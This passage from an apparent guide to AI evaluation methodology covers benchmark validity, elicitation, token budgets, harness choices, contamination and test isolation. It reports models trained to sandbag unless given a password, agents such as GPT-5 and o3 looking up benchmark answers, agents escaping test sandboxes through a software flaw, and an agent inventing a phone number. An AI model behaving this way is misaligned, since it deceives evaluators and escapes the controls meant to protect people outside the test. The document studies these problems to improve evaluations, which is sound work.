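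Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its construct. The standard for evidence was low, and a paper could meet it by, for example, arguing that the tasks came from real work.

These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Figures that depend on fine distinctions, such as whether a definition is contested, are therefore less certain than their decimal places make them look. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

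### When the tasks aren't hard enough

Items also have to cover the right range of difficulty. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, and their successful attempts determine each task's length. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

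p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's "50% time horizon".

Estimating h requires tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By 2026, METR was running out of tasks that agents usually fail. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite took 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Five tasks are far too few to distinguish a model with a 16-hour horizon from one with a 55-hour horizon. If all five took exactly 16 hours and b were 1, the first model would complete 2.5 of them on average and the second would complete 3.9.

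This is roughly what happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 16-hour figure marks the upper end of the task suite and shouldn't be read as the model's limit. METR warns that measurements above that level are unreliable. Its earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

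The mix of tasks also affects results below the ceiling. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time of horizons for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them, and it said the update had highlighted the importance of defining that distribution.

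The suite also covers only certain kinds of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Software can mark all of METR's tasks automatically, none involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. The results are informative about self-contained technical tasks with checkable answers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI could replace an office worker. Witkin goes too far in concluding that it is hard to say what of substance the benchmark shows at all.

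METR has since tried to widen the range. In November 2026 it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

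### Can a finite test measure general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, however many tasks it has. Their title refers to a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

They argue that researchers put together famous benchmarks in much the same way. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, became a standard test of whether computers could recognise objects in general, but 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

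Better sampling could fix the shortage of Chinese photographs, but no sample can represent a category that has no defined boundaries or proportions. The refund agency can weight its strata because 5% of its claims are contested. There is no such figure for "language understanding". If one team devoted 1% of its items to negation and another devoted 20%, no fact about language would show which was right.

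A defender of benchmarks can reply that a benchmark doesn't need to represent every task. Evaluators can limit the range of tasks it covers and then show that scores predict performance outside the test. Raji and colleagues accept limiting the range, since they recommend benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks". Evidence of prediction matters because a test can be useful for prediction without being a representative sample.

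Desai and colleagues' results give this reply some support. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did, so a model's rank on one set of questions indicates a good deal about its rank on another. But all the benchmarks in the study used single exchanges and automatic scoring, so the results are evidence only that benchmarks of this kind predict one another.

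Evidence about real work is less encouraging. METR reports that agents did substantially worse in follow-up work when it judged their output as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from METR's results greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and neither the two companies' tasks nor METR's are a random sample. Still, he plausibly attributes the gap to benchmark builders selecting tasks whose success a machine can check.

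The reply works best for an organisation like the refund agency, which can check its prediction directly. Before dropping review, the agency could have clerks check the next 2,000 claims. They should find about 39 errors if the test was representative, so finding 80 would mean that the new claims differ from the archive in some way. The delay would cost about $6,300 in lost savings. Someone who claims to have measured general intelligence can't run this check until they say what the score is supposed to predict, which makes their claim narrower.

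### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

Some work is too varied to list, or takes so long that evaluators can test it only once or twice. For such work, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting with live services or users. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and researchers closely study the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score.

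They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. A task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, which can inflate scores. But an agent can also fail a task it is able to do because a website's anti-robot check blocks it.

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. In the first evaluation, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

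People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. The logs also showed that it had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms, which a pass-or-fail mark would not have shown.

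The experiment shows that an agent can get an app published with very little help, but not how often it would succeed. Even an agent that succeeds only one time in ten has a 10% chance of producing a result like this on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues say that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. Averaging results across CRUX's tasks wouldn't make sense either, because the researchers choose tasks they think the agent's set-up might be able to handle.

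How much this matters depends on the decision. One success is enough for Apple, which needs to know whether automated submissions are possible so that it can prepare for a flood of them. The refund agency needs an error rate, which is nearly impossible to estimate from one success.

Kapoor and colleagues' first recommendation is to state what ability the evaluation measures and what would follow from success. They illustrate this with an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that computers can run. Admirers said the agents had done months of expert work in days, while critics said the product was well below professional standards. Both could be right, because it was unclear whether the experiment was testing sustained work or professional quality. The other recommendations are to record every human intervention, analyse and publish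 the logs, monitor the agent as it works, do a trial run first and report the cost.

The refund agency could use an open-world evaluation to improve its list of strata. It might let the agent handle 20 live claims while staff read every step before any money goes out. This would reveal little about the error rate, since even an agent that got 8% of claims wrong would have about a one-in-five chance of getting all 20 right. But staff might notice a customer using the same receipt for two claims, which the archive doesn't show because it stores each claim separately. The agency could then add duplicate claims to the task universe, estimate how common they are and include some in the next test.

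## How much effort should go into bringing out what the system can do?

Once the agency has its test claims, it has to decide how to set up the agent that will settle them. Suppose the 1.95% error rate came from the vendor's set-up, which used the highest reasoning effort and a prompt that engineers had spent weeks refining. The agency plans to save money by using a lower effort setting and a short prompt of its own, and with these settings the agent gets 3.6% of claims wrong. If the agency relied on the vendor's figure and dropped review, errors would cost it $10.80 a claim, while a clerk's review costs $9, so it would lose $72,000 a year.

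The agency could also adopt the vendor's set-up. Errors would then cost $5.85 a claim, so this would be cheaper than keeping the clerks if the extra computing cost less than $3.15 a claim. Whichever set-up it chooses, the agency has to test the one it will run.

### Whose performance should the test show?

An evaluation can measure what one fixed configuration does, what typical users get, or the most that a capable user could get. The refund agency needs the first. A consumer group that wants to know whether a public chatbot gives claimants correct advice needs the second. The group should collect questions as claimants type them, including misspellings, and leave the chatbot on its default settings. Better wording would probably raise the score but make it a less accurate measure of the advice people get.

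An official who fears attacks on infrastructure needs to know the strongest performance the likely attacker could get from the system. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A software developer with no security training probably couldn't build a team of cooperating agents, but a foreign intelligence service could. Once someone publishes such a team, though, the developer can download it. If the official wants the result to hold for a year, the evaluators should use somewhat stronger methods than the developer could manage today.

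### What evaluators can adjust

| Lever | How it can change the result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Clearer instructions prevent misunderstandings and some refusals. | The full text, the versions tried and the reason for the final choice |
| Examples | Worked cases show the model the format or the method. | Each example and where it came from |
| Tools | A calculator or search engine can make up for an ability the model lacks. | Each tool and what it can reach |
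| Scaffold | Memory and a working loop let the agent recover from mistakes. | The code version, and what happens when the history gets too long |
| Reasoning effort | More reasoning before each answer usually helps, at a higher cost. | The setting and any limit per answer |
| Number of attempts | Each attempt is another chance to succeed. | The number, any feedback between attempts, and how the final answer is chosen |
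| Token budget | A low cap ends long tasks early. | The cap, the tokens used and the share of runs that reached the cap |
| Further training | Training can remove refusals, but it can also teach a new ability. | The training data, the amount of training and the resulting model version |
| Safeguards | Refusals can hide an ability. | Whether they were on, any attempts to bypass them, and the effect |

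Evaluators commonly measure the computing used in an attempt by counting tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The total isn't enough to reproduce a result, because ten short attempts and one long attempt can use the same number of tokens and have very different chances of success. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends also reporting how the system divides its budget, its rule for stopping, how it combines answers, and any calls to a second model that checks them.

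Published reports often omit even the total cost of the runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi of well-known papers on agent benchmarks, which found almost no disclosure of run costs. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a system scored higher because it was better or because more was spent on running it.

Whether to switch safeguards off depends on the target. If anyone can download a model and retrain it, evaluators assessing its dangers should assume that attackers will remove its refusals. The refund agency should leave the safeguards on, since its agent will run with them.

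Evaluators also need a rule for handling the failures that remain. METR proposed one in 2024 for tests of dangerous abilities. METR called a failure spurious if a small, general fix would remove it, as when the software cuts off the end of the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Evaluators could fix such failures even during the final run, or count them as successes. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical concept, evaluators were to try to fix that on practice tasks but leave any similar failure in the final results. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

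Counting a refusal as a success makes sense when the evaluation measures what an attacker could eventually obtain. At the refund agency, a refusal leaves a customer without a decision, so it should count as a failure. The International Network still directs people who test agents to an example protocol from METR.

### How tuning on the test inflates a score

Suppose the agency's agent gets 4% of claims wrong with its initial prompt, and staff try to improve the prompt using 200 test claims. The agent gets eight of them wrong. Staff read those eight files and add a line to the prompt for each, explaining, for example, that one furniture shop writes the month before the day on its receipts. They run the same 200 claims again, the agent gets them all right, and the agency reports an error rate of zero. But claims that arrive during the year will have other peculiarities that the new lines don't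 cover, so the true error rate may still be close to 4%.

Picking the best of several prompts can inflate the score even if nobody reads the files. Suppose staff try 12 prompts on the 200 claims, and each prompt has a true error rate of 4%. If the prompts fail on different claims, the best one will make only about four errors, an apparent error rate of 2%, and the agency would drop review. The effect is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same claims.

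ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an extreme case, a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness and scored 97.1% on a game that was already known and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The International Network calls tuning on the items used for the reported run one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators use two to five items to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% once, for the reported run. They shouldn't look at the last set while tuning.

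With 600 claims, the agency might explore with 4, tune on 450 and keep 146 for the final run. If the agent then got three of the 146 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 5.9%. Tuning would not have biased this estimate, but the interval would be too wide to show whether the true rate is below a threshold of 3%.

The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. The agency has tens of thousands of old claims, so it could tune on 450 and keep several thousand for the final run. If it is buying a finished configuration that nobody will adjust, it needs no tuning set.

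The shares also don't work for very small benchmarks. A quarter of 12 tasks is only three, and an evaluation that consists of one long simulated cyberattack can't be split. In those cases, evaluators can tune on similar tasks from elsewhere. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3, publishes some games for practice and keeps others hidden for official scores. It also tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and improvement, because each round would make the hidden games a little more like a tuning set.

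### How much difference the token budget makes

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular each gave recent models far more room than usual on private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

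s(B) ≈ a + c × log₂(B),

where s is the success rate, B is the budget, and a and c depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On this formula, each doubling would add 5.4 points. An official with a 10% threshold would clear the model at the first budget and restrict it at the second.

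The larger runs cost AISI about $10 each on average and never more than $60, although the total cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats.

Irregular suggests judging budgets by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure should fall, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it can miss what a well-funded attacker could do. In AISI's example, the small budget uses at most 40 million tokens per success, while with the large budget the failed attempts alone use about 117 million. The rule would favour the small budget, at which the model looks six times less capable.

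Larger token budgets help much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Raising the FrontierMath budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, nearly doubling an already large budget of about 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points, and a very large increase on HealthBench also added 0.3. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

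AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. This is consistent with the small gains above because many published software tests already allow more than 1 million tokens. A claim that more compute helps therefore needs to include the starting and final budgets.

Some of the gains also came from letting models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without feedback. In both cases, McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

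An attacker can often use the more generous count, since a working attack reveals itself. The refund agent can't, because nobody tells it which of three proposed settlements is correct before it pays. (How to turn several attempts into one score is a question for the scoring rule.)

A low token cap reduces scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. One of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, AISI treats it as a lower bound. It now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which extra compute doesn't help models complete new tasks.

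Most of this evidence comes from one institute, AISI, and it is strongest for hacking, where an agent can test whether its work succeeded. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

### The same settings for every model, or the best for each?

ARC-AGI-3 became the best-known dispute over this question when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model's scores in two harnesses, with the cost of each run (to the nearest thousand dollars):

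| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,000 | 98.4% for $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,000 | 98.4% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These features are as much a part of the scaffold as of the harness, so the two columns differ in both the system tested and the test itself.

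Reasoning effort changes scores a lot in the first column but very little in the second. Evaluators who tune one setting at a time can therefore misjudge its effect. The small differences within the second column may be due to chance, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Every run cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so readers can't infer the real budget from the policy.

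ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score because other companies' models are tested through the same interface. It also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It worries that a high score with custom software may reflect the intelligence of the people who built the software.

In July, OpenAI had already argued for using the best settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's products do neither. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as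 many output tokens.

OpenAI is right that identical settings aren't neutral, because a plain interface favours a model that writes good notes over one whose developer trained it to rely on stored reasoning. The second column is more relevant to customers who will use OpenAI's memory features. But when every developer chooses its own settings, the ranking also depends on who has the best engineers and who tried the most configurations. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

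The worst option is to compare a score from a custom harness with one from a standard harness. Many reports set Astra's 99.9%, which came from a custom harness, beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard one. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so Astra wasn't the only model to get near-perfect results with custom software.

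Even when every model is tested under the same settings, the results depend on which settings the evaluators choose. AISI caps its regular series on hacking ability at 2.5 million tokens per task. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that the cap keeps results comparable. But AISI later found that, for models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. With the higher limit, the length of task that a frontier model completes 80% of the time rises from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI had earlier said the longest task in the suite was 12 hours.

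McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. This shows whether a new model is better at every budget or only at large ones. Evaluators can also give each model the same tuning items, staff hours and computing budget, and let the settings differ. This suits a buyer choosing between two vendors' agents, because the buyer would adapt whichever one it bought.

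### When elicitation fails

One genuine success shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, but repeated failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right set-up. *The Elicitation Game* tested this with models that researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Better prompts recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, the models with the more robust form of hiding showed the ability only after further training. Evaluators who tried only prompts would have concluded that those models couldn't write the code.

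The researchers built these models for the experiment, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models have hidden abilities. It does suggest that evaluators should vary their methods when they suspect deliberate underperformance by the developer or the model itself, because another hundred prompts may all fail for the same reason.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumption that their elicitation was good enough, and halt development if they can't. It also concedes that many of the assumptions behind evaluations can't currently be justified well. Applied strictly, the rule could therefore stop much development without any sign of danger. Some supporters might accept that, but most governments probably wouldn't.

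A more modest requirement is to have a second team try to beat the first team's score. Suppose two teams each spend six weeks on a model, allow 50 million tokens per attempt and retrain it to remove refusals, and neither gets it above 4% on the official's test. That is useful evidence about what attackers with similar skills and resources could achieve. An attacker with a year and a much larger budget might still do better, so the official should include the limits of the teams' effort in the decision along with the 4% score.

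## Under what conditions is the test run?

Even after the agency has fixed the agent's set-up, the conditions of the run can change the result. Suppose it gives the agent 2,000 old claims, and 40 get no answer before the time limit because the model provider's servers are overloaded. The agent settles 38 of the other 1,960 wrongly. The error rate is 1.9% if the agency leaves out the 40 unanswered claims, and 3.9% if the harness marks them as wrong. At the higher rate, the agency keeps its clerks.

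In everyday use, an unanswered claim would go to a clerk, which neither figure reflects. If the clerk's work costs the usual $9, letting the agent work alone costs $5.88 a claim (38 errors at $300 plus 40 claims at $9, divided by 2,000), which is still cheaper than reviewing everything. The agency should therefore report wrong settlements and missing answers separately. It should also check which claims went unanswered, because if the time limit mostly cut off contested claims with long files, leaving them out would make the test easier than the job.

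The agency might record its conditions like this:

| Condition | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact dated version, not a name like "latest" that the provider can attach to a new model |
| Provider | The company whose servers run the model, and any intermediary that passes on requests |
| Sampling settings | The same as in everyday use |
| Harness | The code version and every default that staff changed |
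| Limits | Ten minutes and 200,000 tokens per claim |
| Network access | A test copy of the customer database and nothing else |
| Isolation | A fresh copy of the database for each trial, with no link to the payment system |
| Failed runs | Rerun up to twice after a provider error, then report as unanswered |
| Who runs the test | The agency's testing team, without the vendor |
| Who holds the items | The testing team alone |

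Each trial needs a fresh copy of the customer's file, because otherwise a refund that the agent records in one trial would appear in the next.

### How much the set-up and the provider matter

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined how choices like these affect published scores. It started with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The four popular software libraries that Epoch compared present the same questions to the model with different instructions. They also have different default settings for temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. One uses 0, two use 0.5 and one uses 1.

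When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Six points on this test is only 12 questions, and Epoch saw variation in the same range when it didn't change the implementation. The differences weren't statistically significant, so they don't show that any library's defaults are better, but they are a good reason not to rank two models that scored 76% and 79% in different libraries.

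Scaffolds made a larger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. A harness often has a built-in scaffold, so evaluators who switch harnesses can unintentionally change the system under test.

The interface the harness uses to call the model can also affect the score, because a generic one may support only some of the model's features. The developer MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through a standard one. MiniMax stands to benefit if people use its interface, but evaluators can check the claim by running the test through both.

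Epoch found the widest differences between providers. Any company with suitable hardware can host an open model, so many providers may offer the same one. GLM-4.6, another Chinese open model, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond at the best providers but below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

Most of the causes Epoch identified have nothing to do with the model's knowledge of science. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived. Others, including Mancer and AtlasCloud, returned empty or incomplete answers. Some cut the model off at a lower token limit than they advertised. A few answers ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. In one case, the intermediary OpenRouter didn't pass the reasoning-effort setting correctly to Amazon's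 service, so gpt-oss performed equally well at low, medium and high effort.

Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong. Under that rule, a model that would answer 80% of the questions correctly scores 40% if half its answers never arrive. Epoch chose the rule to expose unreliable providers. In its regular benchmarking, it resolves nearly all errors before reporting a score. The low GLM-4.6 figures therefore show what can happen in a careless run, and readers can't rule out the same problem in an evaluation unless they know how the evaluators treated failed requests.

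Evaluators can catch many of these faults by first running a benchmark where the model's score is already known. A newly released model has no known score to compare against, and Epoch found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models. The first scores after a release therefore deserve the most suspicion.

On GPQA Diamond, at least, most developers' own scores closely match Epoch AI's independent runs, which suggests that systematic exaggeration is rare. But a multiple-choice test gives a developer little to adjust. An independent run is more useful on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where the choice of scaffold alone can change a score by 15 points.

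### Contamination and secret items

Even a faultless run gives a misleading score if the model saw the test items or their answers in training. The refund archive is confidential, but the vendor may have received some of last year's claims when it adapted the agent for the agency. The agency should therefore test on claims it closed after it last gave the vendor data.

People who publish benchmarks have less control, since anyone can copy their questions to another website. One simple precaution is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that they put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from memory, its training data probably included one of the files or a discussion of them, though a model that can't complete it may still have seen the questions. The method also depends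 on developers' cooperation and misses copies of the questions that omit the string.

A stronger remedy is to keep the items private, as Scale AI did with some of the data for its chemistry benchmark DualChem. The company's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those tests than on similar new ones.

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Organisations submit datasets that nobody else can see, and developers submit models for testing on them. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme is still very small. It started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* warn that readers shouldn't expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

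Private test questions don't stay entirely private if evaluators send them to a model on someone else's servers. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service could provide a reference score for an open model, but often has weaker data security than other providers. Evaluators may have to choose between the service most likely to run the model correctly and the one least likely to expose the questions. If only the developer hosts the model, as with some closed models, they have to rely on its promise not to keep the questions.

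Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If 5% of the answers in a private key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and outsiders can't discover why. They also can't judge whether the test measures what its developers claim, and they have to trust whoever holds the items to say who else has seen them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch. A protocol should therefore name the test's funders and everyone with access to the items.

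Hiding test questions is easier to justify than hiding test procedures, because a government can publish its time limits, network rules and treatment of failed runs without revealing any answers. But the Trump administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, despite an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

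### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can also find the answers during the test. Even if the agency removes old decision letters from the claim files, the agent may find the same decisions in the current customer database. For example, it might open a claim from last March, see in the customer's record that a clerk paid $140 in April, and pay $140. To prevent this, the agency needs a copy of the database as it stood when the customer made the claim.

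CAISI, the NIST centre, searched the logs of its own past evaluations for such cases. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The model doesn't have to break a stated rule or intend to deceive anyone. (Models can also fool the scorer without solving the task, which is a problem for the scoring rule.)

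On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, the agent has to find a secret string. Earlier competitors had posted solutions online. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes how GPT-5 downloaded such solutions, searched them for text in the string's usual format and submitted what it found. CAISI confirmed three such successes by GPT-5 and one by o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but none by the other models. Agents also found a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

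SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, because developers have already fixed the bugs in later versions of the software. In two cases, o3 downloaded newer code and used it to write its own fix. Agents may not need the internet to find these fixes. The Decoder describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench after reading existing solutions in the test environment, where someone had left each project's complete history, including future changes.

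Models successfully looked up answers in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs, though the search tool can miss cases. CAISI saw many more attempts than successes. Such low rates hardly affect an average, but they matter more when comparing models, because the only models that succeeded on Cybench were among the newest and most capable. The effect can be much larger elsewhere. NIST's *Background* cites a test in which Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, and models' performance fell by about 15%.

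Cutting off the internet would stop agents from looking up answers online, but they also use it for legitimate work. In CAISI's logs, they mostly used it to install software, and on hacking tasks they sometimes consulted manuals. A test of what a skilled attacker could do may need full internet access, since the attacker will have it. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to allow only software installation and selected websites on hacking tests. The document also recommends deleting leftover files that reveal solutions.

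Evaluators should state the rules in the task instructions and enforce them. CAISI never told models that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions. On another benchmark, its rules were too broad and forbade research that a human expert would normally do. If nobody enforces a rule, a model that obeys it may score lower than one that ignores it. Evaluators can review the logs and discard or fail runs in which a model broke the rules.

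Differences in network access can also make two published scores incomparable without anyone noticing. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It discovered the difference by reading their logs, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting.

### Isolation from real systems

In 2026, agents under test reached real computer systems that their testers hadn't meant them to touch. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes two ways this happened. In some tests, a supposedly closed environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and at least one model had been told it had no access. In another, agents broke out through a previously unknown software flaw. Even a contract that lists the permitted targets correctly can fail to protect anyone if the test environment doesn't match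 it.

Isolation is part of the protocol because an agent that escapes the test environment can harm people who never agreed to take part, and can find answers or tools that the test was supposed to exclude.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published US guidance on test conditions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It says "super intelligence" where most people would say AI because, as ExecutiveGov explains, an executive order directed agencies to use that term. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

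Before a test, operators should give agents access only to what the task requires and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, ideally with a strict list of permitted destinations. They should use each environment once where possible, limit communication between agents, and be able to stop an agent quickly. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, including weaknesses nobody mentioned.

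The remaining practices, as summarized by National Law Review, apply during and after a test. During the test, operators should monitor the model, harness, computer and network, and keep agents away from the logs. They should also plant "canaries", which are tripwires that catch agents leaving the permitted area (unrelated to the canary strings that mark benchmark files). After an incident, they should stop the agents involved, preserve the evidence and restart only once they have verified that the repaired controls work, for instance by replaying what the agents did. They should also notify anyone whose systems the agents compromised.

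The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits or controls. One of its examples is an unauthorised financial transaction. If the refund agency's harness were accidentally connected to the live payment system and the agent paid last year's customers a second time, this probably wouldn't count as a control incident, because the agent did what the agency told it to do. The agency would still lose the money, so it needs to test its own connections as well as watch for disobedience.

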